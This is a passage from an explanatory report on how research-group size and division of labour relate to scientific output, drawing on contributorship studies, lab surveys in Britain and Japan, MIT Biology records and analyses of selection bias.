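People who hold the third view think a group's organisation matters more than its size. Two labs of ten people can work very differently. In the first, a PI plans every project and nine students carry out the experiments. In the second, a PI and three postdocs plan the work together, and each postdoc guides two students. A study that records only the number of people treats these labs as identical, although the first PI has nine beginners to direct and the second has three trained scientists who handle most of the daily questions.

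This view could also explain why studies of research teams disagree about returns to size. Suppose the large groups in one sample have experienced postdocs and technicians, while those in another consist mostly of students. Size could then appear to help in the first sample and hurt in the second, even if size itself had little effect. On this view, a funder would learn more from how a group divides its work than from how many members it has.

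### What specialisation gains and costs

Someone who does the same task for several projects usually gets faster and better at it. If one student in a lab does all the sequencing, the others don't have to learn it, and the lab may need only one set of tools. In *The Division of Labor in Teams*, Haeussler and Sauermann attribute the gains from specialisation to practice and to avoiding repeated investment.

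Dividing work also requires coordination, and how much depends on how closely the tasks are connected. Two people who each measure half the samples can pool their results at the end. If one prepares the samples and the other measures them, they have to coordinate at the handover. If one runs experiments and the other analyses the data, they often need much more contact, because an odd result may call for a new experiment, which then changes the analysis. Coordination is also harder when people cannot easily write down what they know, such as how a healthy cell culture looks.

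Groups don't always find a good division of labour by themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) ran an economics experiment in which group members decided what knowledge to acquire. When production required diverse knowledge, the efficient arrangement was for one member to learn the rare part and help the others. Most groups eventually reached an efficient arrangement, but some settled on an inefficient one. Research labs, which the experiment did not study, may face a similar problem whenever people leave and newcomers arrive.

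Specialisation can also narrow a student's training. A student who runs one instrument for four years may contribute to many papers without ever choosing a question or writing up a result. That student would be poorly prepared to lead a group, even though the lab's publication record would look excellent.

To compare teams, Haeussler and Sauermann calculate the share of a project's tasks that each member takes part in:

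G_i = (a_i1 + a_i2 + … + a_iK)/K

Here K is the number of tasks, and a_ij is 1 if member i took part in task j and 0 if not. The average of G_i over all members describes the whole team, and a lower average means more specialisation. Their example compares two teams of five people, each team with four tasks. In one team, four members do a single task each and the fifth does two, which gives an average of 30%. In the other, one member does one task, three do three each and one does all four, which gives an average of 70%.

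### Who does what on a paper

Some journals require authors to state who did what. Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues (2016), in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, collected these statements from 87,002 papers in Public Library of Science (PLOS) journals, mostly in biomedical research and clinical medicine. They compared each author's tasks with how long ago that author first published.

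| Task | Share of authors who took part | Mean years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analysed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

Junior scientists do most of the experiments and senior scientists do more of the design and writing, as expected in a lab with a PI and students. Authors who did only one task most often performed experiments. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, 27 to 29% of authors did a single task and at most 10% did all five tasks, compared with about a quarter who did all five in mathematics and physics.

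First authors took part in more than 82% of the tasks in every discipline, last authors in 60 to 68%, and middle authors in as few as 42%. The work behind a paper therefore depends heavily on one or two people, even when it has many authors.

Haeussler and Sauermann studied how the shares of specialists and generalists change with team size, using about 13,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*. They defined specialists as authors who did at most 20% of the listed tasks and generalists as those who did more than 60%. The share of specialists rose with team size up to about 15 authors, where it reached around 30%, according to *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), a summary of the published study. The share of generalists fell until teams had about ten authors, then held steady at around 18%. Large teams may keep some generalists because someone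 has to combine the members' work.

As a team grows, its new members join in some tasks much more than others. Haeussler and Sauermann found that 90% of the authors in teams of two helped to write the paper, compared with 32% in teams of 20. The share who performed experiments fell only from 63% to 51%. In a team of 20, about ten people therefore do experiments and six write, so the extra people mainly add to the experimental work. They suggest that planning and writing take a similar amount of work however large the project is, or are harder to split.

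Contribution statements have weaknesses. Authors negotiate them, and a senior scientist may claim a part in designing the study after one conversation. Larivière and colleagues cite analyses of biomedical articles in which 18 to 19% had honorary authors and 8 to 11% left out someone who had made a substantial contribution. They also suspect that the equal contributions reported in physics partly reflect generous authorship customs. The statements don't record how much each person did, and they leave out lab members who are not authors.

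The categories are also coarse and omit supervision and raising money. Journals have since adopted a standard list of 14 roles. *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy* applied this list to 30,054 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018.

### Whether dividing the work improves it

Specialisation and citations both increase with team size, but that doesn't show that specialisation causes the increase in citations. *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations* reports that scientific influence rises with team size, and infers that division of labour makes science more productive. This inference assumes that larger teams divide their work more, which the paper didn't test by measuring who did what.

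Haeussler and Sauermann's results cast doubt on the inference that dividing labour more leads to more citations. Across all the papers they studied, more division of labour went with more citations. Among teams of the same size, however, those that divided their work more received fewer citations. Papers that a larger share of the team had helped to write received more.

This comparison holds size fixed, as the third view requires, and suggests that organisation matters. It links better papers to shared writing rather than to a stricter division of labour. However, it doesn't show that sharing the writing improves a paper, because authors may be keener to help write one that already looks promising, as Haeussler and Sauermann point out. Some of their other findings depended on the analysis. Their working paper reported less division of labour in interdisciplinary projects, while the published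 study reported more.

### Traces of the work in LaTeX files

Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used LaTeX macros to look for clues about which coauthors wrote a paper, rather than relying on what authors report about themselves. Many mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Its users can define macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. People often reuse their macros from one paper to the next, so the macros in a joint paper can be compared with those in its coauthors' other papers.

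Pei and colleagues downloaded the source files of 1.6 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and listed the macros each scientist had used. They matched the macros in each joint paper to its authors' lists. If two authors had both used a macro before, both received credit. They estimated each author's share of the writing by dividing that author's matches by the total for all the authors. In one 2012 paper, eight macros matched an author named Huber and 40 matched a co-author named Lindner, so Huber's share was 1/6 and Lindner's 5/6. The method produced estimates for 583,817 scientists on 730,914 papers.

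Pei and colleagues calculated how each author's macros were spread across the labelled sections of 411,808 papers to find out who worked on which parts. First authors concentrated more than their co-authors on technical sections, such as methods, experiments and results, while last authors concentrated on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion. In fields where the last author is usually the PI, this fits the common picture in which the PI frames the question and a student works out the answer.

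They checked their estimates against 469 authors' self-reported contributions. Of the people the method identified as writers, 87% had reported writing, and the method identified 71% of those who reported writing. They also had editing histories for two papers, which had 14 author records in total. The ranking by macros correlated at 0.6 with the ranking by actual edits, which is encouraging but rests on very few people.

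The method probably gives senior scientists too much credit, because they have a long list of earlier macros to match and a student writing a first paper has none. Lindner had 195 macros on record and Huber 26, so part of the gap between their shares could arise because Lindner defines macros more often. Students may also copy their supervisor's macros, which would credit the supervisor with text the student wrote. The method suits mathematical fields best because macros mostly appear in equations.

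The result about sections describes how each author's own contribution was divided among sections, so a PI who wrote only two paragraphs of the introduction would appear strongly "conceptual". Pei and colleagues also count the acknowledgements as a conceptual section, although writing them takes little theory. They show that authors divide the writing, but they don't test whether this makes a group more productive.

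### Task allocation in Japanese laboratories

The most direct evidence comes from actual research groups. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015), in *Organizational design of University laboratories*, asked Japanese biology professors who did which tasks in their labs and compared the answers with the labs' publications. An earlier version, *Adaptating Organization in Science* (2013), reports that 396 of the 900 lab heads contacted in 2010 replied. The main analysis used the 309 labs with at least one PhD student and one junior researcher, which had 9.2 people on average.

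Shibayama and colleagues divided research into planning, execution and writing. Planning meant choosing a subject, forming a hypothesis and designing the experiments, while execution meant doing the experiments and analysing the data. Lab heads rated everyone's role in each task as none, supporting or leading. Members other than the head had a leading role in planning in about a third of the labs, and the head had a leading role in execution in about half. Only 35% of labs followed the textbook pattern in which the head plans and the members do the experiments.

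The table shows how a one-point increase on that scale related to the logarithm of citations per staff member. Shibayama and colleagues classified a lab as basic if its head described its research as mostly basic, and as applied otherwise.

| Change in who does the work | Basic labs | Applied labs |
|---|---|---|
| Members do more of the planning | +0.418 | +0.357 |
| The head does more of the experiments and analysis | +0.465 | −0.390 |
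| The head does more of the writing and members less | +0.465 | +0.145 |

If these are natural logarithms, labs whose head leads the experiments instead of supporting them have about 59% more citations per staff member in basic research and about 32% fewer in applied research. This contrast is the strongest finding in the survey. The figures for writing are much less certain, and the one for applied labs could easily be due to chance.

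Shibayama and colleagues attribute the contrast to how predictable the work is. In basic research, plans change with each surprising result, and a head who works at the bench can spot a mistake or a discovery that a student would miss. One head told them that heads who had left the bench sometimes misread results and gave "silly instructions", which members followed anyway. In applied research the plan changes less, so the head's time may be more useful elsewhere.

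These comparisons come from a survey at one point in time, so they don't establish that changing the division of tasks would change output. Heads may let members plan because the members are unusually able. The link between members' planning and citations was clear at highly ranked universities but not at the others, which fits that explanation. The measure of output also divides by the number of heads and junior researchers, leaving out students, so a lab with many students can look productive because its output includtheir work.

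Shibayama and colleagues did not compare the effects of organisation and size, so their survey also does not show whether organisation matters more. The two effects may be hard to separate, because the best division of labour may depend on a lab's size. In basic research, having the head work at the bench was a greater advantage in larger labs, while having the head write was a greater advantage in smaller ones.

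### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

Supporters of small groups and supporters of good organisation both often cite the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, which capped its groups at eight people. The LMB has about 700 staff and has produced a dozen Nobel laureates, according to *The strategy behind one of the most successful labs in the world* (Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig, 2024). The study draws on the institute's archive, including records of management and board meetings, and on interviews with managers and outside collaborators.

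*A management strategy for producing scientific breakthroughs* (2024), a summary from King's College London, attributes much of the success of the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology to the way it is run. Small teams share resources, and the institute reviews each project every five years. Because the teams are small, the institute can move them to new work quickly if it ends a project. Managers judge a team partly by whether other groups in the institute take up its tools, and tenure does not depend on strict publication targets.

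Sharing resources removes one of the main handicaps of a small group. At the ratio in the British biology survey, a group of eight could afford only about half a technician, but twenty such groups could together employ about ten, and each technician could specialise. The PIs would keep their independence, and their students could still go to an expert when a measurement failed.

The LMB shows that small groups can make major discoveries in biology when they have good services around them. It is much weaker evidence that its rules caused the discoveries, because Gebel and colleagues chose the institute for its success, and others may have followed similar rules with ordinary results. The physicist Athene Donald mentions in *Is Bigger Always Better?* (2020) that the Sainsbury Laboratory, a plant research institute in Cambridge, also set a firm limit on group size, but one more example from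 the same city isn't enough to show that such rules lead to discoveries.

The LMB's reputation also attracts exceptional scientists, who might have done well under other rules. And because the institute adopted several unusual policies, nobody can tell from its history which of them mattered. For instance, it promotes many of its own people, which universities often avoid for fear of academic inbreeding, and this policy may have helped or hindered it.

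### What staff scientists and senior postdocs can take over

Senior postdocs can take over much of the students' day-to-day guidance, and the Japanese survey suggests that experienced members can help with planning too. Labs that gave junior researchers a leading role in planning had more citations per staff member than labs where the head kept control of it. Also involving PhD students in planning brought no further gain in basic labs and may have done harm, although it seemed to help in applied ones. The "junior researchers" included assistant professors as well as postdocs, so the result probably overstates what a new postdoc could do.

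There is less evidence on staff scientists. Shibayama and colleagues left technicians out of their analysis of tasks because technicians usually take part only in execution. But a staff scientist with a doctorate and ten years of experience in microscopy can tell a student that an experiment won't answer the question, and will still be there when the next student arrives. Staff scientists can also take over scheduling and progress checks, which some alignment programmes give to research managers.

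The PI still has to choose between projects. A postdoc who runs one project has an interest in continuing it and may know little about the others. The PI can balance risky projects against safe ones and has the authority to stop either. One Japanese lab head described a PhD student who persisted with an unpromising idea until later publications proved it wrong. A postdoc would have had even less power than the lab head to stop him. The PI also has to account to the funder for the money, which would be hard without following the work.

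Writing is also difficult to delegate, at least in basic research. Someone has to select from several people's results and explain why they matter to the field, which takes broad knowledge and the authority to leave out a colleague's work. The survey offers weak evidence for this, since it found that basic labs did better when the head led the writing. But having the head lead the writing conflicts with training, because students learn to write papers by writing them.

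Delegating supervision to postdocs doesn't fully replace mentoring by the group leader. Donald recalls a postdoc whose PhD supervisor had met him about once a term. She thinks first-rate postdocs might make up for part of such neglect, but she doubts that a remote supervisor can provide a useful training programme. Postdocs also need guidance themselves, and they need their own papers to get their next job, so guiding someone else's student takes time away from their own research. Most leave within a few years, often before the students they were guiding have finished.

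## Does output per member fall as a group grows?

In British biology, larger groups publish fewer papers per member, but the newest members seem to add about as much as earlier ones did. The average falls mainly because one principal investigator's contribution is spread over more people. Older data from biomedical institutes show no fall, while data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) suggest that each added member contributes less as a lab grows. These findings probably differ partly because the researchers defined a group differently.

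### Papers and people in British biology

Cook and colleagues emailed 2,849 PIs in biology departments that had entered the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. They analysed the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for five years, about 14% of those contacted. Each PI reported how many people were in the group that day. Cook and colleagues then searched a publication database for the papers that PI had published in the previous five years.

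Larger groups published more papers, but fewer per member. The number of papers rose with group size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice the size of another published about 48% more papers, or about 26% fewer per member. The exponent was almost the same (0.56) for papers with the PI as first or last author, so collaborations do not explain the pattern.

Group size was a poor predictor of any single group's performance. PIs had published between 0 and 177 papers, and group size accounted for less than 20% of that variation. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in the average impact factor of the journals where groups published.

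Citations per paper also rose only slightly with group size, with an exponent of 0.12. Cook and colleagues call this diminishing returns too, but the label is misleading for an average per paper, which nobody would expect to double when the group doubles. Total citations are the better comparison. Adding the exponents for papers and for citations per paper gives roughly 0.7, so total citations per member probably fell as well, though more slowly than papers per member.

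### Why the average falls

Large groups might be inefficient, for example because members wait for the PI's attention, or they might only dilute the PI's larger contribution. To find out, Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original counts:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the PI

On this line, a PI with no group publishes 10.1 papers and every member adds 1.9. Marginal output is constant, as in the invented lab where each newcomer added two papers, but papers per member fall from 10.1 for a PI alone to 3.5 in a group of five and 2.3 in a group of 20. The PI appears to contribute 5.3 times as many papers as each member.

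A straight line would fit badly if large groups were inefficient, so Cook and colleagues tried two curves. The first added a squared term, which lets each new member's contribution shrink or grow with group size. It raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −2,927.89 to −2,927.35. Twice the difference is 1.08, far below the 3.84 needed for significance in the usual test. The second curve could level off, but the best-fitting version was almost straight, at about 9.8 papers plus 2.0 for each member.

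These tests found no sign of inefficiency, but they provide little evidence about very large groups because most of the groups had fewer than ten people. The power law and the straight line also diverge at larger sizes. With an exponent of 0.57, the power law predicts that a new member adds about a third less to a group of 20 than to a group of seven, whereas the straight line predicts the same addition to both. One of the paper's referees preferred the straight line, arguing in PeerJ's *Review History* (2015) that adding one to every count before taking logarithms could bias the exponent. When Cook and colleagues left out the one group with no papers and did not add one to the counts, the exponent rose only to 0.62.

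The claim that a PI contributes as much output as five members is less secure than the finding that output rises linearly with group size. The database search found papers by the PI's name, so it missed papers that members wrote without the PI. A referee of the first draft also noted that PIs usually coauthor their members' papers, while members do not usually coauthor all of the PI's.

David Currie, another referee, raised the deeper problem that nobody observed students or postdocs working without a PI. The 1.9 papers are therefore the difference in output between a PI's group and a similar group with one fewer member. If a PI who takes on a student writes one fewer paper alone, and the student's work produces three, the total rises by two and the student seems to have contributed only two. Cook and colleagues accept that a PI's own contribution may decline as the group grows, and that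 they cannot detect this in their data.

The timing of the survey probably exaggerated the PI's share as well. Group size was recorded for a single day, but the papers came from the previous five years. A PI who reported an empty lab might have had three students until the previous summer, and their papers would count as the PI's solo work. Errors like this make the line flatter and raise its starting point. A PI alone therefore probably contributes fewer than 10.1 papers, and each added member more than 1.9.

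### One PI with twelve people, or three PIs with four each

According to the straight line, one PI with 12 members publishes 10.1 + 12 × 1.9 = 32.9 papers in five years. If the same 12 members work under three PIs, four to each, the three groups together publish 3 × 10.1 + 12 × 1.9 = 53.1.

| Arrangement | People, PIs included | Papers in five years | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PI with 12 members | 13 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
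| One PI with 14 members | 15 | 36.7 | 2.4 |
| Three PIs with 4 members each | 15 | 53.1 | 3.5 |

The gain of 20.2 papers comes entirely from the two additional PIs, at 10.1 papers each, because the 12 members add 22.8 papers in either case. The second row is a fairer comparison with the third because both have the same number of people, and the three small groups still publish 45% more. However, the total of 53.1 may count some papers twice, since three PIs in one department are likely to write some papers together.

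PIs also cost more than students and postdocs. Cook and colleagues calculated that more PIs would be the better investment unless the average member costs less than 20% as much as a PI. This threshold follows from the line, where a PI adds 10.1 papers and a member adds 1.9, so a member is better value only if they cost less than 19% as much as a PI. The next table gives papers per unit of cost, with the cost of employing one PI as the unit.

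| Cost of a member, relative to a PI | One PI with 12 members | Three PIs with 4 members each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Cook and colleagues had no figures for actual costs, but they thought it unlikely that a British PI cost more than five times as much as the average postdoc or PhD student. They therefore recommended hiring more PIs. Their calculation leaves out the laboratory a new PI may need, which could be expensive in an experimental field, and the teaching that universities also pay PIs to do.

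New PIs would probably be weaker on average, as Cook and colleagues concede, and the line gives a rough idea of how much weaker they could be without lowering total output. If a PI costs as much as three members, hiring one means giving up the 5.7 papers those members would contribute. The new PI would have to contribute at least that many, or 56% of what the average PI contributes. This assumes that members do equally well under the new PI, which may be optimistic if the PI chooses weak projects.

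### The origin of "10 to 15 members"

Many people know the British study for the conclusion that the ideal lab has 10 to 15 members. That figure comes from the preprint, an early version posted online before peer review, and the published version does not contain the conclusion. In the preprint, Cook and colleagues reported that the number of papers rose linearly with group size, while impact factor and citations rose to a maximum and then declined. Their abstract described the curves as shallow and concluded that neither impact factor nor citations depended greatly on group size.

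News reports gave the maximum more prominence. Grant reported in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* that the ideal lab for producing well-cited studies had 10 to 15 members. Behind the Black's *Scientists discover that bigger is not better* relayed a news text that recommended the same size for publishing "the most papers". That contradicts the preprint, in which the number of papers kept rising. Grant also reported that the microbiologist Mark Pallen of the University of Warwick was not convinced that 10 to 15 was ideal.

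In his referee's report, Currie also doubted the maximum because it depended on very few large groups. He asked whether it would remain after a logarithmic transformation, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Reading from the graph, he put the average impact factor at about 5.5 for groups of 10 to 15 and about 4 for a PI alone, and he thought such a small difference was an argument for small groups.

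Cook and colleagues then redid the analysis with logarithms. Their published paper no longer reports a peak, only that impact factor and citations rise weakly with group size. A straight line on logarithmic axes cannot show a peak, so the new analysis doesn't rule one out, but the original evidence for it came from a few groups.

The revision also changed the paper's description of its main result. The preprint reported no evidence of diminishing returns in papers for a fixed number of PIs, while the published abstract reports diminishing returns. Both descriptions fit the same 398 groups because the preprint describes marginal output and the published abstract compares output with group size.

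### Whether each newcomer adds less in a large lab

The best evidence that marginal output falls comes from an elite department, MIT Biology. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) used the department's complete personnel lists for 1966 to 2000, which covered 119 PIs and 5,694 lab members. With these lists, Conti and Liu could match each year's members to their lab's output, which avoids one weakness of the British survey, its reliance on data from a single day.

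The average lab had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians. Howie reports in *Who to Hire?*, an article for a laboratory supplier, that each additional member was associated with about a quarter of a paper more per year. This gain shrank as labs grew, and output declined beyond 25 people. Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?*, from a graduate school in Texas, repeats the same figures from an article in *Science*.

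Output per member was already falling at the average lab size. The labs published 7,844 papers in 1,482 lab-years, or about 5.3 per lab each year. A typical lab had between 11 and 15 people, depending on who counts as a member, so the average was between 0.35 and 0.5 papers per person each year. A new member who adds 0.25 papers a year lowers that average. Unlike in the British data, a new member's contribution also shrank as labs grew.

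The figure of 25 is less certain than the flattening. Researchers often estimate such a figure by fitting a curve that must turn down somewhere if it flattens at all, and there may be too few large labs to show whether output really falls. Howie reports a turning point of 22 people for papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. This is close to 25, but both estimates come from the same labs, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

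In a study reviewed by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues, Kretschmer looked at about 450 molecular biologists in 56 groups and found that diseconomies of scale might begin above 6 to 12 members. The largest productive labs at MIT are about twice that size or more. The country is unclear from the paper, so it is hard to tell whether different kinds of group explain the gap.

A third estimate comes from geography, although it is for teams of coauthors on papers. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* covers professors hired between 1991 and 2010 by American universities that offer doctorates in geography. Professors whose papers had more authors on average published more papers, both in total and per year, up to an estimated peak above six authors. Only 4 to 5% of assistant and associate professors and 9 to 10% of full professors averaged six or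 more. Allowing for a peak also improved the fit very little, typically adding less than 3% to the variation explained.

Even before that peak, output rose more slowly than the number of authors. Full professors whose papers averaged at least two authors when they were first hired published 2.7 papers a year, compared with 1.9 for other full professors. They published 46% more, but by then their papers had 64% more authors. The difference may reflect how credit accumulates more than it reflects productivity, because every co-author counts the same paper.

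### Postdocs, students and technicians

The results from the British survey and the MIT records agree much more closely on which kinds of members add papers than on the best group size. Both analyses estimate the gain in papers from adding one person of a given kind while holding the numbers of the other kinds fixed.

| One more | British biology, papers in five years | MIT biology, papers per year |
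|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 3.48 | 0.31 |
| PhD student | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Other researcher | 1.98 | – |
| Technician | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |

In both places, an additional postdoc is associated with a little over twice as many additional papers as an additional student. Postdocs have more training, and universities have already selected them from among former students, as Cook and colleagues point out. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a student would gain from a few more years in the same lab.

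Students do better when output is measured by major discoveries. Conti and Liu counted a paper in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* as a breakthrough. Graduate students contributed as much to these papers as postdocs who had their own fellowships, while postdocs without fellowships made no observable difference. Technicians also contributed to breakthroughs, although they had no detectable effect on the total number of papers. Liu suggested to Howie that students may be better placed to work on long, risky projects.

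This may be consistent with the British survey, where groups with more PhD students published in journals with slightly lower impact factors on average, because the two studies measured different things. If a student adds one paper in *Nature* and four in minor journals, the lab's chance of a breakthrough goes up while its average impact factor may go down. MIT can also choose among exceptionally strong applicants, so its students may not resemble the average British PhD student.

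The result for technicians may reflect which labs hire them. A technician who keeps the microscopes running may make every project faster, but a lab may also hire technicians because its experiments are slow and difficult. Such a lab would publish few papers for its size even if its technicians were indispensable. Neither study provides grounds for dismissing technicians, and the MIT finding on breakthroughs suggests that they help.

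### Studies that found output proportional to size

Cohen reviewed the older evidence and concluded that output per member does not change with group size. His own data covered 127 laboratories at Rockefeller University in New York, the National Cancer Institute in Bethesda and the National Institute for Medical Research in London. Each additional scientist was associated with about 1.1 more publications a year, in labs ranging from one scientist to 46. The rate did not differ significantly among the three institutions, and Cohen found little evidence that the relationship between lab size and output was nonlinear.

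He also checked whether large labs padded their totals with minor publications. For Rockefeller, he did a separate count of only journal articles, books and doctoral theses, leaving out book reviews, editorials and chapters in collections. Labs with ten more people produced about seven more of these publications a year, and the share of all publications that were of these types did not change with lab size.

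If the PI's contribution is separate and fixed, Cohen's result conflicts with the British survey. One explanation is that Cohen (1981), in *Publication Rate and Laboratory Size*, counted senior staff, students and attached workers together in each London laboratory. A 20-person lab could therefore include several senior scientists, while a biology group in the British survey had exactly one PI whatever its size. If a lab doubles its senior scientists along with everyone else, their contribution per member stays the same, and total output can double.

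Cohen's statistical method may also have contributed. He reasonably required his lines to pass through zero, because a lab with no people publishes nothing, but any straight line through zero makes output proportional to size. The British line, rewritten to count everyone in the group, starts at 8.2 papers and rises by 1.9 per person. Cohen could not have obtained this line with his method. He also tried curves through zero, which should have bent if small labs had a large advantage per person. Cook and colleagues suggest that he had too little data to detect such an advantage.

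Other studies in Cohen's review also point to proportional output. Among 172 randomly selected Swedish groups in natural science and technology, a group's size and age together explained only 4% of the variation in papers per scientist. Among 45 American space research groups, size had almost no correlation with supervisors' ratings of productivity. Cook and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of microbiologists that found a similar result to Cohen's, but they also cite studies from Germany, France and Mexico in which output rose less than proportionally with group size.

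Cohen's review also shows that a counting error can make one group size look optimal. The Pakistani researcher M. M. Qurashi had recommended keeping most applied laboratories below 100 scientists, and sections within them below 30. His early figures counted papers over two years, and his later ones over one. Because the laboratories were growing, this made the smaller early workforces look about twice as productive as they were. When Cohen converted the figures to annual rates, output was proportional to the number of scientists.

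Industrial evidence has a similar problem. Halperin and Chakrabarti ranked 225 American companies by sales and found that papers per dollar of research spending rose as they included smaller companies. Cohen objected that sales are a poor guide to how many scientists a company employs, so the ranking does not show that small research departments are more productive.

### The count of published studies

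The review by Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues found that none of these patterns had majority support. Of its 51 papers on scale, 12 studied research teams and reached one overall conclusion. Another six studied the productivity of individual researchers, and some of them compared it with team size.

| Finding as scale increases | Studies of research teams | Studies of individual researchers |
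|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 3 | 2 |
| Increasing returns | 3 | 1 |
| Constant returns | 3 | 1 |
| Gains at first, then losses | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 |

This tally can't settle the question, because it counts a small survey the same as a careful study of hundreds of labs. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues tried to grade the quality of the papers but found the methods too varied to compare. Some of the papers share an author (Cohen wrote three), so they are not all independent. The search ended in 2014, before the British survey and the MIT study appeared.

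Six of the 51 papers compared groups within individual research institutes or departments, which is more informative because those groups are more likely to have similar facilities and rules. Three found diseconomies of scale, one found economies, one found constant returns and one was unclear. Six papers are very few, but they suggest that some of the advantage large groups show in wider comparisons may come from their institutions.

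### Consequences for the three views

The case for large groups depends on each new member adding more output than the last, and neither the British nor the MIT data show this. Currie also found no sign in the British survey that members made one another more productive. Three team-level studies in the 2017 review did find increasing returns, so the effect may exist in some kinds of research.

In the British data, output rises in a straight line with group size, so moving members between existing PIs would not change the total number of papers. A department that cannot hire another PI could therefore put students wherever the equipment or the best projects are. But the MIT results imply that a lab that already has 20 people would gain little from another four.

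If each added member adds the same output, a cap on group size achieves little unless the money saved funds new PIs. The case for small groups is strong where capable people are waiting for posts and a PI costs perhaps two or three times as much as a member, but weaker where good PIs are scarce. It also depends on the PI's 10.1 papers being a real contribution. None of these studies rules out that productive PIs attract more members, rather than members raising output, and the two explanations can lead to different policies.

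In the British survey, group size leaves more than 80% of the variation in papers unexplained. That remainder includes the effects of the PI's ability, the field, teaching duties and luck, so it doesn't measure the effect of organisation. The make-up of a group is better evidence for the view that organisation matters more than size. On the British estimates, six postdocs add 20.9 papers in five years and six PhD students add 9.2. Choosing postdocs instead of students therefore makes as much difference as adding six average members, although the postdocs cost more and the lab trains fewer new scientists.

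## Does size raise output, or do productive leads attract more people?

Both are probably true. After China opened to the world in 1978, American mathematicians of Chinese heritage gained more doctoral students and published more, so mentees can raise a lead's output. But productive leads also win more grants and attract more applicants. Comparing large and small groups therefore tends to overstate how much the members add, because some of the difference in output reflects the lead's ability. The studies that deal best with this problem use sudden events that the scientists did not choose, though most measure something slightly different from the effect of adding one person to a lab.

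### How selection distorts the comparison

Suppose lead A would publish four papers working alone, lead B would publish eight, and every member truly adds one. A has two members and publishes six papers. B has eight members and publishes 16. Someone who sees only these totals finds ten more papers for six more people:

(16 − 6)/(8 − 2) = 10/6 ≈ 1.7 papers per member

Six of the ten extra papers come from B's extra members, and the other four come from B being the more productive scientist. A funder who gave A six more members would expect 16 papers and get 12.

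More generally, if n is the number of members, a is what each lead would publish alone and β is what a member truly adds, a line fitted across many groups has the slope

β + Cov(a, n)/Var(n)

The second term is the bias. It is positive whenever more capable leads have larger groups, and in the example it equals 4/6, or about 0.7.

The same error makes leads look less important than they are. The line through A and B implies that a lead with no members would publish 2.7 papers, but even A would publish four. Correcting for selection would therefore strengthen the case for spreading people over more leads.

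Selection can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose a lead's first four members add two papers each, the next four add one each, and any further members add nothing. Three leads of different ability could then produce these totals:

| Papers the lead would publish alone | Members | Papers the members add | Total papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 28 |

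The totals rise by exactly two papers per member, even though the last four members of the largest group add nothing. The straight line that Cook and colleagues found in British biology is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that each added member raises output by the same amount.

### Why productive leads have larger groups

Grant reviewers favour applicants with strong records, and students apply to people whose work they have read. Output can also bring growth when a lead is no more able than others. A lead who makes a lucky discovery may use it to win a grant and hire two postdocs. A survey taken the next year would find a larger group and more papers, even though the papers came before the growth. Surveys that compare today's headcount with the previous five years' papers, as the British one did, are especially prone to crediting group size for earlier output.

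A wealthy department may also offer better equipment, less teaching and more student places, so its labs would publish more even if their extra members added nothing. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) illustrates how much differences between departments can matter, although it is not about group size. Foreign-trained professors published 0.09 more papers a year that ranked among the most cited 1%. That gap shrank by 96% in comparisons within the same institution, field, rank and year. Their lead in total papers shrank much less, from 1.13 a year to 0.89. A study of group size that ignores the institution could therefore be badly wrong about highly cited work but only moderately wrong about the number of papers.

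The role of selection varies by field. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) examined whether the quality of researchers varied with group size in Italian universities. In 59 of 183 fields, any link between size and productivity might have come from the quality of the researchers. In the other 124, quality was fairly even across size classes. But the study measured size by research staff, so it provides little evidence about how students choose a supervisor.

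### Which papers belong to which group

Even if leads had equal ability, counting errors could distort the measured effect of group size on output. If large groups collaborate more with other labs, counting each joint paper in full makes their members seem more productive than they are. Dividing the credit for each paper among the groups that wrote it would reduce this error.

In many fields, lab leads are customarily listed as authors on nearly everything their labs publish. This helps researchers find a group's papers, but it can exaggerate how much mentees raise the lead's own productivity, because the lead's count rises when a student writes a paper, even if the lead did little of the work. Searching by the lead's name also misses papers that members publish without the lead, so it can understate the group's output.

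Counting papers too soon can also lead researchers to underestimate how much an added member produces. A new student may publish nothing for two or three years, so if a lab grows from four members to eight, that year's count will show eight people with the output of four. Random errors in a one-day headcount also lower the estimate. If they make up a quarter of the variation in recorded size, the estimate will be a quarter too low.

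| Source of error | Estimated output of one more member |
|---|---|
| Abler leads attract more people | Too high |
| Past output pays for growth | Too high |
| Better departments have larger groups | Too high |
| Large groups collaborate more and get full credit for shared papers | Too high |
| The study finds members by looking for co-authors | Too high |
| The study misses papers that members publish without the lead | Too low |
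| New members have not had time to publish | Too low |
| The headcount comes from a single day | Too low |

In the British survey, selection would make the estimate of 1.9 papers per member too high, while the one-day headcount would make it too low. These errors partly cancel, but they may not cancel exactly.

### Following the same lead over time

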